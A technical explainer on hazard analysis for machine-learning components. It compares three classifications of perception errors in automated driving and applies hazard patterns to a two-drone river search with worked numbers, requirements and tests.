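*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) gives two reasons for the difficulty, both from earlier work by Salay and Czarnecki: people cannot interpret the component's internal logic, and they often cannot write a specification for it. If engineers could specify exactly what a person looks like in an image, they might not need to train a detector.

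Teams tend to set a target for average performance, which can hide high error rates in the cases that matter most. Suppose a team allows a robot's detector to miss up to 5% of workers in a test set of 10,000 images, each showing one worker. The detector misses 285 of the 9,500 workers photographed in good light and 200 of the 500 photographed at dusk. Its overall miss rate is 4.85%, so it passes, although it misses 40% of workers at dusk.

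*EPSM* (2025) similarly criticizes the standard scores for detectors: precision (the share of detections that are real), recall (the share of real objects detected) and F1 (a combination of the two). On the DeepAccident dataset, the paper's own safety score revealed dangerous errors that the standard scores did not.

### Hazard contribution modes

A hazard contribution mode is a way a learned component's output can cause a hazard. Smith and colleagues classify hazardous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether the developers could have expected them from testing.

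| Mode | Meaning | Example from Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | The component performs as it did in testing and its output is accurate, but the output is still hazardous | After roadworks, a car correctly measures its distance from the old lane markings and follows them out of its lane |
| Expected with error | The component performs as it did in testing, but its error is large enough to be hazardous | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts over it |
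| Unexpected and accurate | The output is the best one by the measure used in training, but it is hazardous in a situation that the developers did not anticipate | A drone banks left to avoid an oncoming aircraft, when the rules of the air require both to bank right |
| Unexpected with error | The component makes a hazardous error that did not show up in testing | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, and the car does not brake |

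An output can be both accurate and hazardous because accuracy and safety have separate limits. Let ε be the size of the error, b the largest error that still counts as accurate, and s the largest error that is safe in the current situation. The output is accurate but hazardous when

s < ε ≤ b.

A component can endanger someone while meeting its requirements. For example, the requirements for a lane-keeping system might count any error up to 20 centimetres as accurate. If the car has only 15 centimetres to spare beside a lorry, an 18-centimetre error is within the limit but hazardous. Smith and colleagues avoid the term "failure mode" for this reason.

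Their example of the old lane markings is less clear. The car's estimate of its distance is correct for the old paint but wrong for the edge of the lane it should be in. Whether the estimate counts as accurate depends on which of the two distances the analyst treats as correct. For the drone, there is no correct answer to compare with, only the reward it was trained to maximise.

The distinction between expected and unexpected failure modes is more practical because it affects the remedy. Developers can try to prevent expected modes by adding the dangerous conditions to the training data, penalising dangerous errors during training and testing for them. Handling unexpected modes depends more on protection while the system is running, such as a monitor that rejects unsafe outputs or a second detector of a different design. One likely cause of unexpected modes is dataset shift, where the inputs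 in use differ from those in training.

Smith and colleagues present the modes as a guide to thinking and say the list is incomplete. Their examples are illustrations, so the paper doesn't show how often each mode occurs or whether analysts who use the list find more hazards.

### Perception failure classes

The second classification, from Molloy and McDermid's *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (2022), concentrates on perception. A car's decision software has to treat the picture of the world it receives as true, because it has nothing else to check it against. Molloy and McDermid call a picture that differs significantly from reality a "hazardous internal system state". Small differences don't count, since every picture is slightly late and imprecise.

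An automated system can misperceive its surroundings because a sensor is dead, degraded or malfunctioning. More often, according to Molloy and McDermid, the software misinterprets the data. They list five classes of perception failure, which the warehouse example can illustrate.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised sensor failure | The software does not notice that a sensor is failing | Dust covers half the lens, and the software treats that half of the aisle as empty |
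| Not detected | An object is in the sensor data, but the software does not find it | A worker in dark overalls stands in front of dark shelving |
| Not classified | The software finds something but cannot classify it, and rejects it | A worker carrying a large box resembles nothing in the training images, so the software discards the detection |
| Misclassification | The software gives an object the wrong label | The software labels a parked forklift as a shelf, so the robot does not expect it to move |
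| Illusion | The software finds an object that does not exist, or grossly misjudges a real one | A reflection in a polished floor appears as a second robot |

The software then has to combine these pieces into a scene, and at this step Molloy and McDermid look mainly for conflicts. Two sensors may give different readings, or the camera images may not match a stored map. The decision software can also override a correct scene, as when a car has begun a right turn and the route planner steers it back to a straight course.

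To find such failures in a design, they adapted the guide words from HAZOP. They started from the original list because it suited images better than Pumfrey's software version, SHARD, which assumes simple data such as single numbers. They dropped "before" and "after" and added "intermittent", which covers an object that the software detects in some images but not others, or whose label keeps changing, as in the Tempe crash.

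A deviation is not always hazardous. In one of their examples, a Tesla's software mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, which could make the car slow down unexpectedly in front of other traffic. In another, the car's display showed a cloud formation as a crossing truck. They judge this error unlikely to be dangerous because the false truck would disappear as the car moved on.

Their worked example is an automated lane-keeping system. They apply the guide words to each piece of information the system needs and record the possible consequences on motorways, A roads and city streets. For example, if the system overestimates the curvature of the road ahead, the car slows down too much and traffic builds up behind it. If it underestimates the curvature, the car enters the bend too fast.

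The second case can be put into numbers. A car at speed v on a bend of radius r has a sideways acceleration of

a = v²/r.

Molloy and McDermid give 3 metres per second squared as the normal limit on lateral acceleration for automated steering. At 30 metres per second, a car reaches that limit on a bend with a radius of 300 metres. If the camera software estimates the radius at 300 metres but the true radius is 200, the acceleration at the same speed is 4.5 metres per second squared, 50% above the limit.

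The tables describe the effects of a wrong output better than its causes. Many rows list "Incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a cause, but an engineer can't learn from this why the network misread the image or what to change. Molloy and McDermid also acknowledge that several of their guide words overlap, and that with experience some of them might be reduced to just "false positive" (detecting something that isn't there) and "false negative" (failing to detect something that is).

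### Single misses and runs of misses

Neither classification determines how many misses are too many. Suppose the warehouse robot takes ten images a second. At 2 metres per second it travels 20 centimetres between images, so one missed detection delays its braking by 20 centimetres and ten in a row delay it by 2 metres. The robot needs 3 metres to stop, so if a worker steps out 4 metres ahead, it can stop in time after one miss but not after ten.

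Suppose also that the detector misses a visible worker in 5% of images. If each miss were independent of the others, the probability of missing ten given images in a row would be

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 × 10⁻¹³.

A robot that watched workers without a break would have such a run about once in 34,000 years.

In practice, misses are not independent because successive images are so similar. In a tenth of a second, the light, the worker's clothes and the shelf in front of them hardly change, so whatever caused the first miss is probably still there. Suppose that after one miss the detector also misses the next image 90% of the time, while its overall miss rate stays at 5%. The probability of ten misses in a row is then

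0.05 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.019,

and such a run begins about every 52 seconds. The 90% is invented, but a test that only counts misses in single images would give both detectors the same score. In the extreme case, a detector never sees one worker in twenty, perhaps because of the colour of their overalls. Its miss rate would again be 5%, and so would its probability of missing ten images in a row.

Long runs of perception errors occur in recorded driving. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives two examples from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. One detection system missed a real object for about 16 seconds, and another reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. These selected examples don't show how common such runs are, but independent errors would almost never produce them.

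### Error sequences: STEAM and MoSAFE

The third classification, from *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023), uses sequences of errors as its basic unit. It builds on ISO 21448, a standard for driving systems that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken. STEAM is a model of how errors lead to harm, and MoSAFE is a method for applying it to a particular design.

STEAM has three main categories:

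- A hazardous error sequence is a particular series of errors that leads to dangerous behaviour, such as misses in images 40 to 65 of an approach.
- A hazardous error pattern describes a whole class of such sequences by their timing and size, such as "at least 19 misses in 150 images".
- A hazardous behaviour pattern does the same for the vehicle, such as "at least 1.9 seconds without braking when it should brake".

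Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate errors from behaviour because later parts of the system can compensate for errors. A tracker may continue to follow a car through a few missed detections, and a planner can make up for a short delay by braking harder. The same idea applies to components other than detectors, such as a prediction component that might repeatedly leave out the possibility that another car will turn. However, neither prediction nor planning has a single correct answer against which to measure errors.

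STEAM also separates conditions that affect the sensors from those that affect the harm. The colour of a stopped car may affect whether a camera system detects it but not how severe a collision is. Ice on the road may do the reverse, and the presence of the stopped car affects both.

In their main case, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It should brake gently, at 1 metre per second squared, and stop 5 metres short. It can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared if necessary. When the detector misses the vehicle, the car stops braking and may speed up again. MoSAFE works backwards from the crash:

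1. The analyst interrupts the braking in a model of the approach and calculates which interruptions can cause a crash. In this case, they must total at least 1.97 seconds.
2. The analyst works out which errors in the planner's input would cause those interruptions. The approach lasts 15 seconds, or 150 steps of a tenth of a second, and a crash requires the vehicle to be missing from the planner's input in at least 19 of them.
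3. The analyst does the same for the tracker. Its rules make the exact answer complicated, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a cautious one and treat any sequence with 19 or more missed detections as possibly hazardous.
4. The detector is a neural network, so nobody can continue this reasoning through it. The team instead measures how often the hazardous pattern occurs in test data for each set of conditions, such as fog or an unusual type of vehicle.

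The severity of the crash rises quickly with the total time without braking.

| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed |
|---|---|
| Under 1.97 seconds | No crash |
| 1.97 to 2.29 seconds | 5.3 metres per second |
| 2.29 to 2.76 seconds | 7.8 metres per second |
| 2.76 to 3.57 seconds | 10.3 metres per second |
| 3.57 to 7.83 seconds | 15 metres per second |

These are worst cases, and the timing of the interruption matters a great deal. By the paper's equations, the car could go almost 7 seconds without braking at the start of the approach and still avoid the vehicle. The 1.97-second limit applies near the end, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 metres per second and is roughly 8 metres away. One long interruption is also worse than several short ones. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds can cause the same 6-metre-per-second impact as two that total 4 seconds.

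Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on a complete automated-driving program in a detailed simulator. After they adjusted the model to match that program, it predicted that 16 misses in a row would be safe. They then simulated several longer sequences of misses, 100 times each. None of the simulations with 23 misses ended in a collision, but 17% of those with 24 did, as did all of those with 27. The model underestimated the number of safe misses mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could whenever it lost sight of the vehicle. The result supports the method but covers only one scenario.

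The method also depends on a design with separate parts. Some newer driving systems consist almost entirely of neural networks that pass each other long lists of numbers. Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that an analyst cannot work backwards through these networks, because nobody can state what a correct list would look like.

### A pedestrian missed at dusk

The three classifications describe the same event differently. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second at dusk and a pedestrian in a dark coat is standing in its lane. The detector should find her at 40 metres but misses her in one image after another.

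| Classification | Description of the event | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard contribution modes | "Unexpected with error", or "expected with error" if tests had already revealed the problem | How many misses are dangerous |
| Perception failure classes | "Not detected", or "not classified" if the software found a shape and rejected it; the guide word is "not", "late" or "intermittent" | How many misses are dangerous, and why the network missed her |
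| STEAM | A run of misses long enough to prevent the car from stopping | Why the network missed her |

STEAM can supply the missing number. If the car needs half a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 21.6 metres. At ten images a second it travels 1.5 metres between images, so it can miss the pedestrian in the first 12 images and still stop before reaching her, but it hits her if it misses her in 13. If a wet road halves the braking, the limit falls to two images. The detector's output could be identical on both roads, so nobody can judge its errors without knowing how well the car can brake.

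The hazard contribution mode depends on what the developers knew. If someone tests the detector at dusk and finds that it fails, the mode changes from unexpected to expected, even though the detector is the same. This dependence helps a team decide what to do, though it would be a flaw in a description of the error itself. A known weakness calls for better training data or a ban on driving at dusk, while only a general safeguard can catch an unknown one.

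Molloy and McDermid's classes can help engineers find what to repair. If the software found a shape and then rejected it, engineers can examine the rule for rejecting shapes. If a radar detected a person when the camera did not, they can examine how the car resolves conflicting sensor data. Engineers have to record what happens inside the software, because an observer outside the car cannot distinguish "not detected" from "not classified".

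All three leave gaps around identity and decisions. Suppose a second pedestrian walks in front of the first and the tracker merges them. An analyst could use the guide word "less" to record that the system reports one person too few, but none of the three has a category for a correct detection attached to the wrong track. Or suppose the car detects the pedestrian on the pavement and wrongly predicts that she will wait there. Molloy and McDermid leave decision-making errors largely outside their scope. The other two can include this error, but it is often unclear what counts as an accurate prediction.

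A team could therefore use Molloy and McDermid's guide words to find candidate errors, STEAM to work out how long each error can last, and the hazard contribution modes to choose between prevention and monitoring. The team would still need to check the identity pattern separately.

### What recent work has added

All three classifications predate 2025. Later work has mostly kept their categories and improved the ways of measuring and detecting the errors.

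Researchers have begun to score errors by their consequences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* measures a missed object by the hardest braking it would demand, and a falsely detected one by the speed the car loses in reacting to it. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that errors of equal size can be unequally dangerous, since placing a truck too far away is worse than placing it too near. Its training method gives more weight to the parts of an object that matter most for safety, which is close to what Smith and colleagues had recommended. In the paper's experiments, this improved both safety-critical detection and ordinary accuracy.

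Other studies show that the number of consecutive misses that becomes dangerous depends on the rest of the system. In the scenario used by *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found a much shorter limit in simulated motorway driving. When the vehicle in front disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of simulations ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. A tracker that kept the vehicle's history might have avoided some of that delay, so a team should not copy a limit of 14 or 24 misses from one design to another.

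Monitors are also starting to use more than one frame at a time. *TRIM* (2026) states that existing monitors for lidar detectors, which sense objects with laser light, check each frame separately. When a detector misses a pedestrian, the system gets no explicit sign that anything is wrong, so this is another silent failure. TRIM looks for signs of a current or approaching miss in how activity inside the detector's network changes over several frames. It requires no change to the detector, so a team could add it to an existing system.

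### Language-model components

Some driving systems now include vision-language models, which take images and produce text or answer questions about them. *Hazard Contribution Modes* was meant to cover any kind of learning, and its perception guide words also apply to these models. A model can report roadworks that don't exist ("as well as") or real ones after the car has entered them ("late").

*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) measured such timing errors in a system that warns of work zones. The warnings were off by 2.7 seconds on average, with a median of 1.3 seconds, so a few very large errors raised the average. At 25 metres per second, a vehicle travels about 68 and 33 metres in those times. The average combines early and late warnings, although early ones usually do less harm. Even with a tolerance of one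 second either way, the system found only 43% of the changes between stages of a work zone, and only 19% of the changes it reported were correct. According to the paper, this is partly because it is hard to decide exactly where a work zone begins.

People and planning software may trust a language model's output too readily because it is fluent. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) warns that errors in this output are especially dangerous when a planner or a human operator accepts it without a check. It also notes that the field has no mature methods for assuring the safety of such systems. Its proposals include testing whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, comparing its statements with maps and traffic rules, and limiting the car to actions that a separate program has verified as safe. The comparison with maps would look for the same kind of conflict that Molloy and McDermid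 listed in 2022. It could catch a reported junction that is not on the map, but it would not help with errors about pedestrians, because maps do not show them.

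## How a pattern is applied to a particular system

To instantiate a pattern, the analyst fills its roles with elements of a particular system. Each way of filling them produces a candidate hazard. Some candidates are impossible or harmless, so the analyst also has to separate these from the real hazards.

The following procedure combines steps from several published analyses, most of them about drones.

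1. Describe the system: its parts, people, modes and information flows, and the individuals it has to tell apart.
2. For each role in the pattern, list everything that could fill it.
3. Combine these into candidate hazards.
4. Discard the impossible candidates and record why.
5. Write each remaining candidate as a hazard, including the conditions under which it leads to harm.
6. Trace its causes.
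7. Derive a requirement, and a test that would show whether the system meets it.

### Two drones and one operator

Suppose a fire service uses two drones, A and B, to search a river for a missing person. One operator stands on the bank with a tablet and a hand controller, and a rescue crew follows in a boat. This example simplifies a mission that Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer worked out with emergency responders. Their paper, *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020), describes such missions by the roles a drone can take, the decisions it may make alone, the permissions that limit those decisions, and the information that people and drones share. A description for the fire service might look like this.

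| Part of the description | Contents |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Two identical drones with cameras, a tablet, a hand controller with two sticks, a landing pad |
| People | The operator, the boat crew, the missing person, onlookers |
| Modes of each drone | Manual, hold, search, return, land |
| Individuals to tell apart | The two drones, and any people they find in the water |
| Information flows | Commands from the operator to the drones; video, position, battery level and mode from the drones to the tablet; the locations of sightings from the tablet to the boat |

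In manual mode, a drone follows the controller's sticks. In hold mode, it hovers. In search mode, it flies a planned route by itself. In return mode, it climbs to a set height and flies straight back to the landing pad. In land mode, it descends and stops its motors.

An analyst listing the individuals that a system must tell apart might include the drones but forget the people in the water. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' scenarios, several drones detect someone at about the same time and must determine whether they have all found the same person. If the system treats two people as one, the boat crew could rescue one and leave the other behind.

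### From modes to prompts

A system with n modes has n(n − 1) possible ordered transitions, so five modes give 5 × 4 = 20. The fire service's design permits nine of them.

| From | To manual | To hold | To search | To return | To land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | – | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Hold | Permitted | – | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Search | Permitted | Permitted | – | Permitted | Forbidden |
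| Return | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | – | Permitted |
| Land | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | – |

The analyst asks four questions, condensed from the mode-change pattern, about each permitted transition:

- What triggers it, and can it happen without a command?
- How does the operator find out?
- Who or what controls the drone during the change, and for how long?
- Who or what else relies on the old mode, and what happens if they don't learn of the change?

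That makes 36 prompts. Each of the 11 forbidden transitions needs only one question, "What prevents it?", which brings the total to 47. A prompt may lead to several candidate hazards or to none.

The 11 prompts on transitions that the design rules out are still useful, because a design document can't prevent those transitions by itself. Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024), in *HIFuzz*, found an example in their own search-and-rescue drones. The hand controller had a switch position for a mode that operators were not supposed to select, and a drone in that mode stopped responding to the controller.

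The 47 prompts deal with one drone at a time. Together, the two drones have 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of modes, and some hazards exist only in certain combinations. The analyst doesn't need to go through all 25, because asking who else relies on the old mode should lead them to consider the other drone.

The identity pattern produces a shorter list. The operator can order a drone into four modes (manual, hold, search and return), and each order can reach A instead of B or B instead of A, which makes eight candidates. The number grows quickly with fleet size. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) cites early research suggesting that one person could supervise around 12 drones. With 12 drones, each order can reach the wrong one in 12 × 11 = 132 ways. If the drones are identical, an analyst can treat most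 of these as one case, but a drone that carries a heavy load or flies over people needs its own entry.

### Discarding candidates

The fire service's analyst can reject some candidates at once. The analyst should record the reason for each rejection and any change that would make that reason no longer true.

| Candidate | Decision | Reason | Look again if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two operators steer the same drone in different directions | Discard | There is only one hand controller | The service buys a second controller |
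| A drone on its way home resumes its search and runs out of power over the river | Discard | The flight software rejected this command in a test on both drones | Anyone updates the flight software |
| A drone switches from land to search while someone is changing its battery | Keep | The manual says that this cannot happen, but nobody has tried it | – |
| An order to return reaches the wrong drone | Keep, low priority | The search loses time, but a drone flying home is rarely dangerous | – |

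Johnson and colleagues used STPA, a method that treats safety as a problem of control, to analyze how an operator approves or rejects flight plans that software proposes for a group of drones. One of its standard questions is whether a command could last too long or stop too soon. They marked this question "not applicable" to plan approval and recorded the reason, which was that approval is a discrete command with no duration. If a later design let the operator approve a plan for the next ten minutes, a reader could see that this reason no longer held.

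### Two hazards in full

The table follows one mode hazard and one identity hazard from the description to a test.

| | Mode hazard | Identity hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A flies home at 40 metres while B is searching at the same height on A's route, and the operator believes that A is still searching at 20 metres | B descends on a command that the operator meant for A |
| Conditions for harm | The drones meet above the boat crew before the operator notices and moves one of them | B is hovering above the boat crew, and reaches them before the operator can stop it |
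| Causes | A changes mode by itself when its battery falls to 30%; the only sign is a single word on the tablet; nobody has compared the two drones' heights | The operator taps the wrong drone, an alert moves the tablet's selection to B, or a technician has swapped the drones' radios |
| Requirement | The tablet rejects any plan in which one drone's return height is less than 10 metres from a height that the other drone uses | A drone obeys the sticks only after it has turned to face the operator and flashed its lights, and the operator has confirmed that it is the right one |
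| Test | Enter plans with gaps of 9, 10 and 11 metres; then, in simulation, drain a battery at random moments and record how close the drones come | Move the selection and swap the radios without telling the operator, and check that the wrong drone never follows the sticks |

The mode hazard comes from the permitted transition from search to return. Suppose A reaches 40 metres when B is 150 metres away. A flies at 10 metres per second and B approaches at 5, so they meet in ten seconds. If the operator is watching B's video, takes eight seconds to notice that A has changed mode, and needs four more to stop one of the drones, the drone stops two seconds too late.

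An alarm tone might reduce the eight seconds to two. That would be enough here, but not if the drones were 75 metres apart, because they would then meet in five seconds and the operator would need six. Separate heights protect the crew even if the operator never notices the change. For example, drone A could search at 20 metres and return at 40, while drone B searches at 30 and returns at 50.

This requirement creates a new problem, because A now has to climb through B's search height. Johnson and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis after every design change for this reason. The fire service could make A wait until B is at least 30 metres away horizontally before it climbs. If B stayed nearby, the tablet would have to tell the operator to move it, because A's battery would be running down.

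The 10-metre gap also assumes that both drones measure their height correctly. If each can be wrong by 4 metres, the real gap could be only 2 metres. In August 2023, one of Chambers and colleagues' drones had a wrong altitude reading and, while flying home, came so close to the ground that the pilot had to take over. The requirement should therefore state the largest altitude error it allows.

For the identity hazard, suppose both drones are hovering at 15 metres, A over the bank and B over the boat. The operator wants to lower A to look under a tree, but the tablet has B selected. B descends at 3 metres per second and reaches the crew in five seconds. The operator, who is watching A, might need three seconds to realise something is wrong and three more to work out which drone is moving and stop it.

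The procedure in this requirement comes from *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026). The system it describes pairs one operator with one drone before the drone accepts any spoken, gestured or on-screen command to move. The operator sends a pairing request containing the operator's position. The drone turns to face that position, becomes ready for commands, and sends a confirmation that may include a light or a sound.

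The turn and the lights matter because they don't depend on the tablet's record of which drone is which. If a technician has swapped the radios, the tablet will label B as A, and its message that A is ready will be wrong. But the operator can see the wrong drone turn. This works only while the drones are in sight, so the service would also have to forbid manual control when they are out of sight.

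Nelson and colleagues attach conditions to each manoeuvre that must hold before, during and after it, and they express some of their requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. The precondition for manual control could be written, for each drone d, as

□ (d follows the sticks → the operator has confirmed d),

where □ means "always" and the arrow means "only if". A program can check this condition throughout a simulated flight.

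They also limit each command to a small movement. A drone descends at most half a metre per command, so B would need 30 commands to reach the boat, and the operator would have many chances to notice the mistake. Their rule on minimum clearance from the terrain would probably help less, because a terrain map does not show boats.

Confirmation takes too long in an emergency, when the operator should be able to stop a drone at once. The simplest way to allow this is a button that puts both drones into hold, so the operator doesn't need to identify either one. The analyst still has to check that both can stop safely, since one might be in the path of a helicopter.

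### Testing with people

Both tests depend on what a person does, and testing every combination of mode, timing and human error with real people would take too long, so Chambers and colleagues automated most of the work. Each of their tests combines a mode, a stage of flight and a human action, such as switching to manual flight while the drone is following its own route. A small set of options for one drone and one pilot produced about 160,524 combinations.

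They ran 700 tests in a simulator, with software in place of the pilot. They then grouped the results and repeated 29 tests with people using real hand controllers to fly simulated drones. Of these, 19 were problematic. By the time of publication, they had tried only one on a real flying field, to confirm that a repair worked.

Two of the eight types of problem were entirely unexpected. One was the forbidden mode on the controller's switch. In the other, the autopilot did not recognise that the pilot had intervened, and both tried to control the drone at once. Several tests also revealed problems that the mode pattern describes, including mode changes that the drone did not announce and changes that the pilot made at a bad moment.

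The four researchers who judged the 29 results at first disagreed about 12 of them. In three tests, the pilot pressed the switch that should cut the motors. One drone landed immediately, one flew home, and one resisted the pilot's commands and crashed. The researchers eventually counted the flight home as a problem too, because it was not what the pilot had asked for. A team can avoid some of these disagreements by deciding before the test what counts as a pass and writing it down.

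The number of trials matters as well. Suppose the fire service runs its identity test 100 times and the wrong drone never moves. If the true failure rate were 3% and the trials were independent, the chance of this result would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

One hundred clean trials are therefore reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 3%, but not that it is below 0.1%.

### An air traffic control example

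An analyst can also start from the points where people and machines exchange information instead of from modes. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) does this for an invented air traffic control system. When an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land, an AI system recommends a new landing sequence, and the human controller either accepts it or makes a different plan. In the December 2023 incident that inspired the example, an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and an overloaded controller missed a chance to land it sooner.

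The analyst begins with a diagram that has one lane for the person and one for the machine. Each observes the situation, interprets it, decides and acts, often at different speeds. Every arrow between the lanes represents an interaction, and the analyst checks each one against a list of generic failure modes.

Most of the generic modes come from six questions about the machine's output: how often it is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same answer, whether a small change in the input changes the answer a lot, how the system handles uncertainty, and how well it performs near the edge of its operational design domain. A further question is whether the person uses the output as the designer intended. The results for the arrow that carries the recommendation to the controller are as follows.

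| Generic failure mode | Specialised failure mode |
|---|---|
| The output is unstable | The recommended sequence changes frequently |
| The person cannot understand the output in time | The recommendation makes no sense to the controller |
| The person cannot understand the output in time | The controller could understand the recommendation, but it takes too long |

Splitting the generic mode in two is useful because the remedies differ. A clearer explanation might help a controller who can't make sense of the recommendation, but a longer explanation would make things worse for one who is short of time.

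Larwood and colleagues then trace the failure's consequences and causes. A controller who repeatedly receives incomprehensible advice may start to ignore all of it, or may accept it without understanding it. The two possible causes they find are unusual data near the edge of the operational design domain and an algorithm that reacts too strongly to small changes. Possible remedies include a warning near that edge, training, and monitoring for controllers who accept or reject an unusual share of the recommendations.

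The example also shows a weakness in the list. Two of the three specialised modes come from the generic mode about understanding, which is not one of the six questions about the machine's output. An analyst who used only those six questions would probably have missed both modes. The paper does say that its questions are not exhaustive and that analysts should add others.

Diagrams of this kind are also limited because they show only the messages that are sent. If a drone changes mode without sending the operator a message, there is no arrow between the lanes to which the analyst can apply the failure modes. The analyst should therefore also check for missing arrows.

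The unstable recommendation is probably a general problem, because Johnson and colleagues described almost the same one for drones four years earlier. There, the software revises its proposed flight plan so often that the operator can never finish checking it. If a person needs 20 seconds to check a plan and a new one arrives every 15, no plan gets a proper review. They therefore required that constant updates never prevent the operator from giving input.

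Their analysis goes further than the air traffic control example in linking causes to requirements. It contains 130 causal scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions the designers still have to answer. Each recommendation refers to the scenarios that led to it, so a designer who wants to remove a feature can look up which hazard it was meant to prevent.

### Reuse across a family of products

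A team that builds many similar systems can save work by doing part of the analysis in advance. *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems* (Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues, 2021) does this for small drones in general. It presents hazard trees, which break each hazard down into its contributing factors, and identifies the mission modes and the points where people interact with the drones. The trees are more specific than a pattern such as "mode change" because they refer to drones and pilots, but a team still has to adapt them to its own mission.

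Six experts used the trees to find hazards in different drone missions. Vierhauser and colleagues report that the trees prompted the experts to think about safety and helped them identify hazards in how people and drones interact. The study can show that trained users find the trees usable, but six people are too few to show how much a typical team would gain.

Hunter, Gohar and colleagues (2025), in *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces*, propose automating some of the adaptation. They imagine an air traffic service that receives requests from thousands of different drones and cannot wait for an engineer to write a safety case for each flight. Their method has two parts:

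- A feature model lists the options for the pilot, vehicle, mission, airspace and weather, and the rules for combining them. For example, the airspace can be sparse or congested but not both. The example model has 51 features and 288,202 valid combinations.
- A safety case with blanks contains the argument that all flights share. Each blank stands for a value such as the forecast wind or the drone's wind limit.

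When a pilot asks to fly, software fills in the blanks in the pattern and checks each piece of evidence. Hunter and colleagues worked through two flights by hand-picked drones, one costing about $1,000 and the other about $50.

| | DJI Mini 4 Pro | DEERC D20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wind gusts | 6 metres per second | 8 metres per second |
| Wind limit | 10 metres per second, from the manufacturer | 3 metres per second, a default value |
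| Flight time needed and available | 16 of 34 minutes | 5 of about 10 minutes |
| Result | Passes every check | Fails on wind |

The same idea would work for hazard patterns, with a system's features determining which prompts apply. Suppose the fire service buys a cheaper version of its drones without manual mode. The remaining four modes have 12 ordered transitions, and the design permits six of them. The analyst can delete the 17 prompts that involve manual mode, which leaves 6 × 4 + 6 = 30 of the original 47.

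However, the remaining 30 answers may no longer be correct. For example, the team may have accepted a hazard in search mode because the operator could take over with the sticks, which is no longer possible without manual mode. A tool that selects prompts by feature therefore also needs to record which features each answer depends on.

Products of the same type can also differ more than their shared description suggests. Plioutsias et al. (2017) used STPA to derive safety requirements for small drones and found significant differences between manufacturers. An analysis of the product type can supply the requirements, but someone still has to check each product against them.

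### How instantiation goes wrong

The most serious mistakes happen when the description omits the part that matters, because later steps are unlikely to recover it. Chambers and colleagues' flight software, for example, required the throttle stick to be fully down before it would start the motors. But a pilot who takes over in mid-air needs the stick at neutral, or the drone drops. The team therefore asked pilots to move it to neutral during take-off, and pilots launching several drones at once often left it slightly out of place.

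In a test flight in spring 2023, a drone climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400, partly because the control stick was just above neutral. The pilot had also not set what the drone should do when it crossed the boundary of its permitted area. The team later changed the software so that drones could take off with the stick at neutral.

The fire service's 47 prompts would probably not reveal this problem, because the description includes the hand controller but not the position of its sticks, and it has no take-off mode. Take-off can have other faults. For several months, Chambers and colleagues' drones had a bug that appeared in about one in seven real take-offs but never in the simulator.

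One remedy is to walk through an entire mission, from unpacking the drones to packing them away, and check that the description covers every step. Another is to compare the description with records of past problems. Chambers and colleagues looked through 272 reported issues in their own project to choose the two incidents they based their tests on.

Analysts can also copy a hazard from another project without its context. "The drone does not return when its battery is low" is a hazard for the fire service, since a drone could fall on the boat crew. But Agrawal and colleagues describe a mission, discussed with the US Navy, in which floating drones search for someone who has fallen overboard. If a drone has found the person and no other help is near, the system switches off the automatic return. The drone stays until its battery runs out, then lands on the water and serves as a beacon. If a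 team copied the fire service's hazard and its requirement to return, the rescuers could lose the person.

Copying an analysis from one system to another can also hide a hazard. The fire service gave low priority to a return order reaching the wrong drone, because it would only delay the search. In the Navy's mission, the same mistake could call away the only drone with the person's location.

The third mistake is to discard a candidate because of an assumption that nobody has tested. Each assumption may seem safe, but the risk adds up. Suppose the fire service discards 20 candidates, and each reason has a 95% chance of being correct. If the reasons are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is only

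0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The team has therefore probably discarded at least one real hazard. It can't test every reason for discarding a hazard, but it can test the reasons used to rule out the worst outcomes and list the others as open questions.

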